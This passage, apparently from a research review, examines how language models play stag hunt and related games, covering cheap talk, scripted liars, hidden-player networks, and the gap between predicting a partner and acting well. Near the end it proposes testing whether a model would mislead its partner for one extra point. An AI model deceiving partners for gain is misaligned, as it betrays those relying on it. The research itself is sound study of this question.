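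That explanation does not require the models to understand their partners better than people do. If both agents run on the same model, as in some of the benchmark's other games, they are likely to share habits and can coordinate without inferring each other's intentions. The human scores come from earlier published research, and people who play one another differ more than two copies of a model do. The comparison is also out of date, since the models are from 2022 to 2024, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o among the strongest.

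A habit of cooperating could also explain another of the benchmark's results. Most models scored below people in a separate group of games that included one-shot and finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. Under the benchmark's scoring, defecting or keeping one's money is the rational choice in those games. A model that cooperated out of habit, without considering its partner, would therefore score low on rationality there and high in the stag hunt.

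### Computing the choice or recalling the game

A language model has probably been trained on many descriptions of the stag hunt. It could choose stag because those descriptions present it as the cooperative answer, rather than because it estimated that the other player was likely enough to choose stag too. Replacing "stag" and "hare" with neutral letters, as Affonso did, removes the most obvious clue. But a model may still recognise the game from its payoffs, especially a standard set such as 4, 3, 2 and 0.

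Zhou and colleagues argue that their games are free of contamination, meaning that models didn't see the test material during training, because the researchers wrote the prompts and payoffs themselves. New wording prevents a model from reciting a stored answer to exactly the same question, but the model could still recognise a stag hunt with different numbers.

Their direct check for contamination used questionnaires rather than games. They changed names and numbers in three well-known tests and found that most models scored about the same as before. GPT-4o, for example, got 88 per cent right on both versions. In one question, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the model must say how long it took to cover half. The altered version changes 48 days to 24. A model that remembered the trick of subtracting one day would answer both correctly without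 working anything out. The results are therefore evidence against memorisation of particular answers, but the models could still have memorised the method.

A better test would keep the stag hunt's familiar appearance but change which choice is best. Suppose hunting stag together gives each player 10, hunting it alone gives 0, and the partner hunts stag half the time. If hare always gives 3, stag is the better choice because the partner only needs to hunt stag more than 30% of the time. If hare gives 8, that threshold rises to 80% and hare is better. Both games are ordinary stag hunts, so a model that recalls a fixed answer would make the same choice in both, while one that calculates would switch.

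Swapping the words would also help test for recall. If "stag" names the safe prize and "hare" the one that needs a partner, a model should change the word it chooses only if it follows the payoffs rather than the familiar story. Affonso cites earlier work in which framing and prompting changed how models played, and planned conditions with cover stories, different goals and personality prompts, but did not run them at scale. The results from the two stag hunts and the benchmark therefore don't settle whether the models relied on recall.

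### Language models as hunters on a grid

In *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, Justus and Baber (2025) called the game a stag hunt in their prompts, which made it easier for the models to recall it. They asked whether language models could stand in for people when training agents to work with humans, because this training takes a lot of human data, which is expensive to collect.

In the first experiment, models judged 15 positions on a five-by-five grid with two hunters, a stag and two hares. The prompt listed the payoffs, 5 points for catching the stag together and 1 for catching a hare, and each hunter's distance from the stag and the nearest hare. The model had to answer with one word. In one example, where the sample answer was "Stag", the model was five steps from the stag, its partner was one step away, and each was two steps from a hare.

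An earlier study had shown the same positions to 30 people with little knowledge of game theory and to expert judges. The table compares the choices of the models and the 30 people with those of the experts. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The percentages, and the kappa for the smallest model, are calculated from the accuracy scores and counts in the paper.

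| | Chose stag | Agreed with the experts | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judges | 45% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | 80% | 0.60 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 37% | 79% | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 45% | −0.03 |
| Human participants | 58% | 53% | 0.07 |

The two larger models agreed with the experts far more often than the human participants did. This supports using the models to imitate experts, but weakens the case for using them as substitutes for ordinary people. The human figures are based on 150 comparisons, although 30 people judging 15 positions should have produced 450. Justus and Baber do not explain the difference.

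Agreement with experts also differs from making the best response. In the payoff table printed in the paper, R is 5, S is 1, T is 0 and P is 1. Hunting stag earns 5 points instead of 0 if the partner hunts stag, and either choice earns 1 if the partner hunts hare. Stag is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better, so the belief threshold is zero and the game is not a stag hunt.

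The payoffs for the two mixed outcomes are probably reversed, an error similar to the one in the maze study's general payoff table. Swapping them gives the lone stag hunter 0 and the hare hunter 1, which fits the game's description and produces a threshold of 1 / (4 + 1), or 0.2. The error probably didn't affect the models, because the prompts include only the 5 points for a joint stag and the 1 point for a hare.

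Even with the corrected payoffs, hare is the better choice only if the partner is less than 20 per cent likely to hunt stag. The experts still chose hare more than half the time. They may have thought the partner very unlikely to hunt stag, disliked the risk, or allowed for the effort of a longer walk. Llama 3.1 8B nearly always answered "Stag". It looks worst in the comparison, but it might have earned the most points with a reasonably cooperative partner.

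In the last experiment, the larger models moved a hunter around the grid one step at a time. Justus and Baber compared the models' paths with those of ten people who had each played nine rounds. A script sent the partner towards one kind of prey 70 per cent of the time and towards the other 30 per cent. The models' paths often looked like the human ones, but the paper gives no numerical measure of similarity.

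The paper is inconsistent about whether the partner hunted stag 30 or 70 per cent of the time. Hunting stag is the best strategy either way, because both figures are above the 20 per cent threshold. If the partner always reaches its target, an agent that always hunts stag averages 1.5 or 3.5 points per round, against 1 for hunting hare. That agent never needs to look at its partner, so a path towards the stag in this experiment is poor evidence that an agent inferred its partner's intentions.

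### Several explanations for one choice

Justus and Baber also added "You are risk averse" or a risk-seeking equivalent to the prompt. In their example with the partner one step from the stag, the cautious version changes the sample answer from "Stag" to "Hare". The distances are the same in both prompts, so the model had no new evidence about its partner. Both larger models shifted in the expected directions, though Justus and Baber note that the small grid left limited room for differences.

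To measure the effect, they subtracted the number of stag choices from the number of hare choices and divided by 15. They called a score above 0.2 risk-averse and one below −0.2 risk-seeking. But a player that doesn't dislike risk will also hunt hare if it expects its partner to. The score could therefore equally reflect a player's attitude to risk or its belief about its partner.

A change in a player's attitude to risk can have the same effect on its choice as a change in its belief about the other player. One way to represent risk aversion is to replace each payoff with its square root, so that each additional gain counts for less. In the 4-3-2-0 game, the payoffs become 2, 1.73, 1.41 and 0, and the threshold for hunting stag rises from 0.67 to 0.84. A player with a belief of 0.75 would then hunt hare instead of stag. If a risk-seeking player squares the payoffs instead, the threshold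 falls to 4 / (7 + 4), or 0.36, and a belief of one half is enough to choose stag.

Training may also have given the model a habit of choosing whatever looks cooperative. A single choice of stag could come from this habit, from confidence that the other player will choose stag, or from a willingness to take risks. Repeating the same prompt a thousand times would measure more precisely how often the model chooses stag, but it would not distinguish between these explanations.

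Telling an agent how likely its partner is to hunt stag can separate the agent's beliefs from its concern for the partner, and can also distinguish these players. The table shows three hypothetical agents in the 4-3-2-0 game. With no information about its partner, the risk-neutral agent assumes an 80 per cent chance that the partner will hunt stag, and the risk-averse agent, whose threshold is 0.84, assumes 90 per cent.

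| Partner's stated chance of hunting stag | Risk-neutral agent | Risk-averse agent | Habitual cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | Stag | Stag | Stag |
| 10% | Hare | Hare | Stag |
| 50% | Hare | Hare | Stag |
| 75% | Stag | Hare | Stag |
| 90% | Stag | Stag | Stag |

All three agents hunt stag when given no information about the partner, but their choices differ in the other rows. If the stated probability that the partner will hunt stag is 50 per cent, a prosocial agent with a threshold of 1/6 would hunt stag, like the habitual cooperator. At 10 per cent, it would hunt hare. The method assumes that the model bases its choice on the stated probability, so a researcher should also check that the model can report it correctly.

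Changing the payoffs is less informative on its own. In van Damme and Carlsson's version of the game, where a joint stag pays 1 and hare pays x, a researcher could raise x until the model switches to hare. A habitual cooperator would never switch. A model that switches at 0.6 could be risk-neutral and believe its partner will choose stag with probability 0.6, or it could value payoffs by their square root and put that probability at about 0.77. Also telling the model the probability that its partner will choose stag would distinguish these explanations.

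A model given a history of play has to infer what its partner will do from evidence instead of being told a probability, which is closer to what a real hunter has to do. Some models clearly respond to histories. In Affonso's cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 5 per cent after its partner had defected. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in either case (2 per cent after cooperation and 1 per cent after defection). Llama 3.3 70B cooperated slightly more after a defection (22 per cent) than after cooperation (14 per cent).

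A model that stops cooperating after a betrayal in a prisoner's dilemma may be punishing its partner rather than predicting what the partner will do next. The last round of a stag hunt is easier to interpret, because punishment can't affect later rounds. The history of play must also be one where prediction and copying lead to different choices. Suppose the partner has hunted stag nine times and then hare once. A model that copies its partner's last choice would hunt hare next. A learner that counts choices, starting from one imaginary hunt of each kind, would put the chance of stag at 10/12, or 0.83, and hunt stag in both of Affonso's games. Researchers can also ask the model for its prediction along with its choice, though this method has its own problems.

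### People whose partners may be using AI

People's expectations of one another can also change when some of them may be using a language model. *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI* (Kube, 2026) reports an experiment, conducted with Dominik Atella-Suri, in which people played for money without using AI themselves. The researchers varied whether the other members of each player's group could consult it. One of the games was a weakest-link game, a many-player relative of the stag hunt that works like the benchmark's minimum-effort game.

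People put in less effort when they knew that others might use AI. They also contributed less in a public goods game. They saw the possible AI users as more socially distant, thought less effort was appropriate, and expected less effort. The share of "conditional coordinators", people who adjust their effort to that of others, changed little.

This pattern suggests that people were as willing as before to match others' effort, but expected others to make less effort. It doesn't isolate the effect of that expectation, because people also thought less effort was appropriate, and a sense of distance could make them care less about the group.

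Small changes in expectation can have large effects in such a game. In the earlier example from Peysakhovich and Lerer's five-player version, raising effort from 0 to 1 was worthwhile only if each of the four others was at least about 84 per cent likely to do the same. If a player's confidence in each of them falls from 86 to 82 per cent, the player's estimate of the chance that all four will make the effort falls from 55 to 45 per cent, and the best choice changes from 1 to 0. The player may therefore give up even if the others have not changed their behaviour or used AI.

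## Language models that exchange messages before they hunt

The language models in the previous section chose without communicating. If hunters can talk first, one can say "I will hunt stag". Economists call such a message cheap talk, because sending it doesn't change the payoffs or commit the speaker to anything. It can still change the outcome if it raises the listener's belief that the speaker will hunt stag above the threshold. Whether it should raise that belief depends on why the speaker would send it, so a listener who weighs the message is also inferring the speaker's intention.

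### When a promise is worth believing

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe two tests a listener can apply to a message. A message is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed has a reason to carry it out. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects a partner to hunt stag does best by hunting stag too. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma fails both tests.

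In 1990, the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that "I will hunt stag" can fail the self-signalling test. Suppose Ann plans to hunt hare in the 4-3-2-0 game. She gets 3 points if Ben hunts stag and 2 if he hunts hare, so she gains 1 point by persuading him to hunt stag. If she plans to hunt stag, she gains 4 points by persuading him. She has a reason to say "stag" either way, so Ben learns nothing about her plan from hearing it.

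Ann has a motive to mislead Ben because T is greater than P. In a 3-2-2-0 game, T and P are both 2, so a player who hunts hare gets 2 whatever the partner does. A player still gains one point by joining a willing partner and loses two by hunting stag alone, so the belief threshold is still 2/3. But if Ann plans to hunt hare, Ben's choice no longer affects her payoff, so she gains nothing by misleading him.

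Bayes' rule shows how honest hare hunters must be for the message to work. Suppose Ben starts with a belief of 0.5. Everyone who plans to hunt stag says so, and a share m of those who plan to hunt hare also say "stag". When Ben hears "stag", his belief becomes

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5m) = 1 / (1 + m).

If every hare hunter says "stag", the receiver's belief that his partner will hunt stag stays at 0.5, and he should hunt hare. If only one in five says it, his belief rises to 0.83 and he should hunt stag. His belief passes the threshold of 2/3 only if fewer than half of hare hunters say "stag". The 3-2-2-0 game does not guarantee this, because a hare hunter there has no reason either to lie or to be honest.

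Farrell and Rabin accept Aumann's logic but suspect that talking would still do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate on the stag. They think people start from the usual meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. People also seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should.

The order of decisions may also matter. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports that Farrell had found Aumann's argument compelling when players choose their move before their message, but unclear when the message comes first. If Ann says "stag" before deciding what to hunt, and she expects Ben to believe her, she has a good reason to hunt stag.

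### How people treat these promises

Clark and colleagues tested Aumann's argument on 160 people at the University of Manchester. In one game, the safe choice gave the same payoff whatever the partner did. In the other, as in Aumann's example, its payoff was higher if the partner took the risk. Each person played ten rounds of one game, with a different partner every time. In half of the sessions, both players began each round by completing the sentence "I intend to choose". The researchers called the choices Red and Blue, but they are labeled stag and hare in the table.

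| | Hare pays the same regardless | Aumann's game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunted stag, no messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both hunted stag, with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Only one hunted stag, no messages | 30% | 27% |
| Only one hunted stag, with messages | 13.5% | 47% |

People announced stag about as often in both games. When both partners had announced it, they hunted stag more than 96 per cent of the time in the game where the payoff for hare did not depend on the partner's choice, but less than half the time in Aumann's game. Without messages, people played the two games alike, so the difference in payoffs seems to have mattered mainly through its effect on trust.

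Farrell and Rabin were also partly right, since messages increased stag hunting in Aumann's game. But the messages also left more players hunting stag alone. With the payoffs from Aumann's own example (9, 8, 7 and 0), the rates in the table would give players an average of 6.3 points without messages and 6.0 with them.

### One word among four models

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), language models can broadcast a single word before each round of a four-player stag hunt. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts hare, the stag hunters get 0. A player who hunts hare always gets 3.

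Stag is therefore the better choice if the chance that all three others will come is above 30 per cent. If they decide independently, each must be more than about 67 per cent likely to come, because 0.67³ is about 0.3. A player who thinks each of the others has a 50 per cent chance of coming should hunt hare, because the chance that all three will come is then only 12.5 per cent.

Some groups contained four different models: Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. Others contained two pairs, each from one model family. The games lasted three rounds.

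| | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with one-word messages |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs from the same family | 52.2% | 100% |

"Stag" made up 73 per cent of the messages in cooperative rounds. Some models sent words such as "together" and "cooperate", which worked less well, perhaps because they name neither choice.

This game favours cheap talk because hare always yields 3, so no model could gain by misleading the others. People in the similar game at Manchester also went from almost never hunting stag together to usually doing so.

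Madmoun and Lahlou conclude that the models understood the value of communicating, settled on a common signal and trusted one another to honour it. But a model that hunts stag whenever it reads "stag" would have done just as well. This rule can even be sensible, because if the message leads the other three players to make the same choice, a player needs to be only 30 per cent sure that they will hunt stag. If they chose independently, it would need to be 67 per cent sure of each partner.

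The pairs of models from the same family cooperated about half the time without messages. Madmoun and Lahlou think similar training could explain this.

The instructions also differed between the two conditions, so some of the improvement could come from the instructions rather than the messages. The researchers asked models without messages to analyse the risk of coordination failure. They asked models with messages to choose a word that would help them coordinate, and then to consider whether the others' words signalled cooperation or a trick. In a useful control, every model would choose a word under the same instructions, but the researchers would not deliver the words.

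### Messages compared with lessons

Madmoun and Lahlou also tried to teach cooperation through a curriculum, a series of increasingly complex games. They tested its effect in a ten-round public goods game instead of the stag hunt. In each round, four players received 20 tokens each and chose how many to put in a shared pool, which the software multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Players could then pay to punish one another.

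Groups on the full curriculum first played two versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a simpler public goods game. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a short strategic lesson, which the researchers added to the players' prompts. These groups earned an average of 153.6 tokens in the final game, 27.4 per cent less than the 211.7 earned by groups that had played no earlier games.

The lessons seem to have caused the damage. The early games were so short that defecting often made sense, and the lessons included advice to defect in later games too. When the researchers replaced them with neutral advice such as "Consider your options carefully", the average rose to 251.1.

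Nobody tested the lessons in a stag hunt, so these results do not show that messages work better than lessons there. In the public goods game, messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent but lowered average earnings from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that players who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

The difference between the games fits Farrell and Rabin's account. With a multiplier of 1.6 and four players, a contributed token returns only 0.4 tokens to the contributor, so a promise to contribute is not self-committing. With a multiplier of 4, the contributor gets the whole token back, so keeping the promise loses them nothing. In that version, messages raised contributions from 55 to 100 per cent. Madmoun and Lahlou also used the version with a multiplier of 4 to check their findings on GPT-4o and o1-preview, so that check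 is not evidence about the stag hunt.

### A player who always promises stag

Messages are harder to use when some are false. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) used the same payoffs but replaced one of the four models with a script that always said "stag" and always hunted hare. (Computer scientists call a deceptive or unpredictable part of a system "Byzantine".) The researchers ran 20 five-round games in each condition.

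Without the script, all four players hunted stag in 77 per cent of rounds. The script made a successful hunt impossible, so the other three players' choices are more informative. They hunted stag 98 per cent of the time in the first round, 43 per cent in the second and 38 per cent in the last.

The models behind these averages responded very differently to betrayal. After the first betrayal, Mixtral hunted hare for the rest of the game in 13 of 13 games and DeepSeek in 19 of 19. Qwen did so in 2 of 15 games and Llama in 3 of 13.

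Hunting hare always earned 3 points and hunting stag always earned 0, so each group's average score shows how often its models hunted stag. A player who trusts the liar once and then hunts hare for four rounds averages 2.4 points per round. Mixtral and DeepSeek averaged 2.42. Qwen and Llama averaged 0.45, which means they hunted stag about 85 per cent of the time.

Qwen may have detected the deception. In the last round of one game, it wrote that one player had consistently hunted hare, but that the repeated cooperative messages might show growing trust. It then hunted stag again, which the record did not justify. Even if the liar had switched to stag, the other two honest players were hunting stag only about 43 per cent of the time by the second round. The chance that both would do so was about 0.18, well below the threshold of 0.3.

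El Mir and colleagues repeated the experiment with other combinations of models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 permanently stopped hunting stag in all 17 of its games. GPT-4o sometimes hunted hare in the first round, before anyone had lied. Qwen gave up on stag more often when it played with these two models and Mixtral, in 7 of 15 games, so its persistence depended partly on the other models in the game.

In another condition, the script still sent the message "stag" every time but hunted hare only half the time. If the three honest players always hunt stag, the hunt succeeds half the time and each of them averages 5 points, against 3 for hare. They should therefore hunt stag despite the script's lies, as long as they can rely on each other.

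By the second round, honest players hunted stag only 62 per cent of the time. The chance that an honest player's three partners would all come was then 0.5 × 0.62², or about 0.19, which made hare the better choice. The honest players averaged 2.37 points per round, less than they would have earned by always hunting hare and less than half of what they would have earned by always hunting stag. To do better, they had to distrust the liar but keep trusting one another, because hunting stag was worthwhile only if each of the other honest players was at least 77 per cent likely to come.

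The models that gave up may have learned to distrust a particular player, or they may have only reacted to failed hunts. In one game, Mixtral named the liar in its written reasoning and predicted another betrayal, which suggests distrust. But a player following the rule "hunt hare after a failed hunt" would have made the same choices. Researchers could test this by replacing the liar with a new player halfway through and telling the others. A model that distrusted only the liar might return to stag, while one that reacted to failure would keep hunting hare.

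### Who hears whom

El Mir and colleagues also ran games without a liar in which they limited whose messages each player received. In a ring, each player received messages only from two neighbours. In a star, a central player received everyone's messages, and the others received only the central player's. The researchers either told the models about these limits or hid the messages without saying so. The table shows how often all four players hunted stag.

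| | Everyone hears everyone | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models know the limits | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| Models do not know | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The researchers conclude that cooperation failed because the models worried about what the hidden players might do, not because they lacked those players' messages. This worry can be reasonable. Suppose a player thinks that someone who says "stag" is 95 per cent likely to come, and that someone it cannot hear is 50 per cent likely. An outer player in the star hears one partner and misses two, so the chance that all three come is 0.95 × 0.5², or 0.24, and hare is the better choice. A player in the ring misses only one partner, which raises the chance to 0.45, so it should hunt stag. The collapse of cooperation in the ring would be justified only if players had stronger doubts, for instance about whether their neighbours would also worry about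 someone they could not hear.

But the prompts differed in other ways. Models that knew the limits were also told to consider what unseen players might have said, and were then asked, "Is it safe to cooperate?" Models that did not know the limits were also not told the number of players. A model in the ring could have thought that it had only two partners, each of whom would need to be 55 per cent likely to come instead of 67 per cent.

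The prompt's wording seems to have mattered even when every player received every message. In that condition, the groups cooperated in 70 per cent of rounds with one prompt and 100 per cent with the other. The experiment therefore shows that describing the network can disrupt cooperation, but it does not show how much of the disruption comes from reasoning about hidden players.

A liar did more damage in a star network, where the outer players could exchange messages only with the player at the centre. Honest players in the star hunted stag 13 per cent of the time if the liar was at the centre and 28 per cent if an honest player was, compared with 50 per cent when everyone could hear everyone.

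### Reports that are also moves

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of unreliable information. The players chose in turn, and each could see the choices earlier players had reported. Every group consisted of copies of one model, and the seven models tested included GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

In the main version, a stag hunt needed at least three of the five players. A successful stag hunter got 4 points, an unsuccessful one got 0, and a hare hunter always got 2. Stag is therefore the better choice if there is a more than 50 per cent chance that at least two of the other four will hunt it. If they decide independently, each needs to be only about 39 per cent likely to hunt stag. If the hunt needed all five players, each would have to be 84 per cent likely to do so.

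The software reversed some players' choices without telling anyone. It showed the reversed choices to later players and used them to decide whether the hunt succeeded. With one player reversed, 97 per cent of hunts succeeded, but with four reversed, only 12 per cent did. If the original choices had counted, 78 per cent of the hunts with four reversed players would have succeeded. Most of the decline therefore came from the reversals themselves, although honest players also chose stag somewhat less often.

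Liu and colleagues compared the honest players' choices with three simple rules for predicting the others. One rule used only the share of stag reports in the current round and matched 82.9 per cent of choices. Another also used earlier rounds and matched 84.6 per cent. The most detailed rule gave more weight to players whose past reports had agreed with the outcome of the hunt, and it matched 85.0 per cent. This gain of 0.4 percentage points over the second rule is little evidence that the models tracked the reliability of individual players.

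But they had little reason to do so. A reversed report misrepresented a player's original choice but correctly showed the move that counted in the hunt, so following the reports was sensible. If the last player saw two stag reports, it could complete the hunt by choosing stag, without inferring anyone's intentions.

The researchers also instructed the models to help the group coordinate on the best equilibrium. This instruction might have led a model to keep choosing stag even when the reports gave it reason to expect failure.

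### Ten hunters who can only watch

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, removed messages and varied how much players could see of one another's past choices. Ten copies of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, played for 20 rounds. Each player scored 20 for a successful stag hunt and 12 for hunting hare, whatever the others did. The stag hunt failed if even one player chose hare.

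The chance that all nine others will come must therefore be above 12/20, or 60 per cent. If they decide independently, each must be about 94 per cent likely to come. If each is only 90 per cent likely to come, the chance that all nine will is about 39 per cent. The table compares this game with the others.

| Game | Stag hunters needed | Required chance of success | Required chance for each other player, if independent |
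|---|---|---|---|
| Madmoun and Lahlou; El Mir and colleagues | 4 of 4 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Liu and colleagues, main version | 3 of 5 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Ilami and Heydari | 10 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.94 |

After each round, all players learned whether the hunt had succeeded and how many players had hunted hare. In some groups, players were also linked to particular others, whose past choices they could see. Ilami and Heydari increased the number of links from none to 90, which let every player see everyone else's past choices. They scored each group by its total points, with later rounds counting slightly less. A group that always hunted stag would score about 2,566, and one that always hunted hare about 1,540.

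The average score was 2,082 with no links and 2,408 with all 90, but the scores showed no statistically reliable trend. A randomly chosen group with no links was slightly more likely to outscore a randomly chosen group with all of them. A few groups that failed badly may have pulled down the average for groups without links.

The links added little that the players needed to know. One hare hunter is enough to ruin the hunt, and the players already knew how many of them had hunted hare. Seeing which ones would help only if some players were more likely than others to change their minds.

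The players nevertheless copied those they could see. Their choices moved towards the earlier choices of visible players more strongly than in any of the other five games in the study, and the players hardly responded to those they could not see. This looks more like imitation than a calculation of whether everyone would hunt stag. A player making that calculation should take every hare hunter into account, visible or not, and the number reported after each round included them all.

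### Separating inference from a shared cue

In all four studies, the payoff for hunting hare was the same whatever the other players did. A hare hunter therefore had no reason to mislead the others, so the studies cannot show whether a language model would recognise Aumann's problem.

Researchers could test this by having models exchange messages in both the 4-3-2-0 and 3-2-2-0 games, which have the same threshold. A model that simply follows the word "stag" would act the same way in both, while one that accounts for its partner's motive for saying "stag" should be more cautious in the 4-3-2-0 game, as people were in Aumann's game at Manchester.

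A researcher could also vary the source of the word, for example by showing one model the message "stag" and explaining that it came from a player in another group and that the model's own partners have not seen it. The message would then be no evidence of what those partners intend and could not serve as a shared signal. If the model still becomes more likely to hunt stag, it is responding to the word itself.

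In the experiments with one-word messages, the models spoke before they chose, the order Farrell thought more favourable to honest talk. If the order were reversed and a model had to commit to hare in the 4-3-2-0 game before sending its message, the message would show whether the model was willing to mislead its partner for one extra point.

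## Predicting a partner correctly and still choosing badly

A player who hunts hare when its partner is willing to hunt stag may have misjudged the partner, or may have judged it correctly and then chosen badly. Both mistakes lose the same number of points. The table shows every combination in the 4-3-2-0 game for a model that predicts what its partner will hunt and then makes its own choice.

| Partner hunts | Model predicts | Model hunts | Points earned | Points lost | Mistake |
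|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | Stag | 4 | 0 | None |
| Stag | Stag | Hare | 3 | 1 | Response |
| Stag | Hare | Hare | 3 | 1 | Prediction |
| Stag | Hare | Stag | 4 | 0 | Both |
| Hare | Hare | Hare | 2 | 0 | None |
| Hare | Hare | Stag | 0 | 2 | Response |
| Hare | Stag | Stag | 0 | 2 | Prediction |
| Hare | Stag | Hare | 2 | 0 | Both |

A researcher who sees only a score of 3 cannot tell whether the model expected stag and responded badly or wrongly expected hare. If the model makes both mistakes, they cancel out and it gets the best possible score.

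A one-word prediction can be misleading too. Suppose the partner always hunts stag, but the model assigns this a probability of only 0.6. When a researcher asks which choice is more likely, the model correctly answers "stag", but it then hunts hare. This looks like a bad response, but 0.6 is below the threshold of 2/3, so hare was the best response given that probability. The model's mistake was assigning too low a probability to stag, which a researcher would discover only by asking for the probability.

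### Two kinds of theory of mind

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most tests of theory of mind in language models measure only the ability to predict others' behaviour and the intentions, beliefs and emotions behind it. They call this ability literal theory of mind. They distinguish it from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to particular partners during an interaction by responding rationally to what they do.

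Their experiments measure literal theory of mind as the percentage of a partner's moves that the model predicts correctly. They measure functional theory of mind by regret:

regret = points from the best possible play with this partner − points the model earned.

They also calculate how many points a player would lose by always making the best response to the model's predictions. Suppose a partner hunts stag in all ten rounds of the 4-3-2-0 game. A model predicts this correctly nine times but hunts hare every time. It earns 30 points instead of 40, so its regret is 1 point per round. A player who acted on the same predictions would have lost 0.1 points per round, so the other 0.9 comes from the model's failure to act on its predictions.

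Regret does not depend on how a player arrives at its choices. Riemer and colleagues accept that an agent could have functional theory of mind without any explicit model of its partner's mind. They think researchers should define a capability by the problem it solves.

They also propose a way to measure how much a game requires players to adapt, which is to pick two partners at random, find the best response to the first, and calculate the regret from playing it with the second. In rock-paper-scissors with partners who each repeat a single move, the average regret is 1 point per round. In the 4-3-2-0 game, if half the partners always hunt stag and half always hunt hare, it is 0.75. A quarter of the time, a player prepared for a stag hunter meets a hare hunter and forgoes 2 points. Another quarter of the time, the reverse happens and the player forgoes 1.

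### A partner who always plays rock

Riemer and colleagues first had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner who made the same move every time. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The prompt gave the rules and the results of all earlier rounds. In separate prompts, the researchers asked the same model to predict the partner's moves.

The comparison was a simple program that predicted its partner's moves by counting the partner's past moves. It had no access to the payoff table and learned by trial and error which of its own moves earned the most.

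| Player | Correct predictions | Points lost per round | Points lost by a player acting on those predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Falcon 40B | 96.2% | 0.973 | 0.056 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |

A player who picks moves at random loses 1 point per round. Llama 2 70B lost almost as much, although it correctly predicted 97 per cent of its partner's moves. Mixtral did best of the language models, but it would have avoided about 90 per cent of its losses by acting on its own predictions.

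Picking each move a third of the time is the Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, and it protects a player against any opponent. Riemer and colleagues argue that if the models split their moves nearly evenly out of caution, that caution makes little sense after an opponent has played rock dozens of times in a row. In the 4-3-2-0 game, the cautious choice is hare, which guarantees at least 2 points. But a model that always hunts hare also fails to use what it could learn from a partner who keeps hunting stag.

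The researchers also tested a repeated battle of the sexes, in which the players get 10 and 7 points if they make the same choice and nothing if they don't. It is the closest of their games to a stag hunt, because each player does best by matching the other. Mixtral predicted 97 per cent of a fixed partner's choices but lost 2.1 points per round.

The researchers' third game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, is a poor test with these partners because defecting is the best response to all of them. This version scores zero on their own measure of how much a game requires adaptation. They nevertheless report that a player acting on Mixtral's predictions would lose between 0.1 and 1.3 points per round, depending on the prompt. These figures are hard to interpret, because a player who responded optimally to each prediction would always defect and lose nothing.

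### How the question changes the prediction

The high prediction scores depend on how the researchers obtained the predictions. In the experiments above, they gave the model a text that broke off just before the partner's next move and checked which move it gave the highest probability. When they instead asked Mixtral a direct question about its partner in rock-paper-scissors, its accuracy dropped from 97 to 60 per cent. When they told it to think step by step, accuracy dropped to 34 per cent, about what guessing would give.

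After 50 lines that end in "rock", a language model can continue the pattern without treating the words as another player's behaviour, so it is less clear that Mixtral knew what its partner would do and failed to use that knowledge. Riemer and colleagues point out that completing unfinished text is closer to what the models originally learned to do, while answering a direct question is closer to the processing needed to make a decision. They found a smaller gap between prediction and play when they used direct questions.

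Some prompts also improved play, but none worked well in every game. Llama 3 70B lost 0.44 points per round in rock-paper-scissors when asked directly for a move, 0.21 when told to reason first, and 0.12 when the prompt also included three examples of good reasoning. In the battle of the sexes, however, reasoning first raised its losses from 1.4 to 2.5 points.

### The argument against existing benchmarks

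From these results, Riemer and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks are "broken". Their argument has four premises:

1. Most benchmarks ask a model to predict or describe what someone else will do or think.
2. When a person answers such a question correctly, we can expect them to use the same understanding when they act.
3. Language models do not reliably do this, so a correct answer may have no connection with how a model acts.
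4. If people are going to let a model act for them, they need to know how it will act.

A high score on such a benchmark could therefore lead people to trust a model that adapts badly to others. Riemer and colleagues want benchmarks to include interaction and to score a model's behaviour separately from its predictions.

The first premise describes tests such as the Sally-Anne task. Sally puts an object away and leaves, someone moves it, and the person taking the test has to say where Sally will look for it. Like the people who rated the nine hunts, that person does not have to act on the answer. Riemer and colleagues accept an exception to the fourth premise, which is that accurate predictions may be enough if a model only advises a person who makes the decisions.

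The experiments support the third premise, although the effect of the prompts leaves some doubt about whether a prediction is a belief. Experiments on people's stated beliefs give good reason to question the second premise, which is about people.

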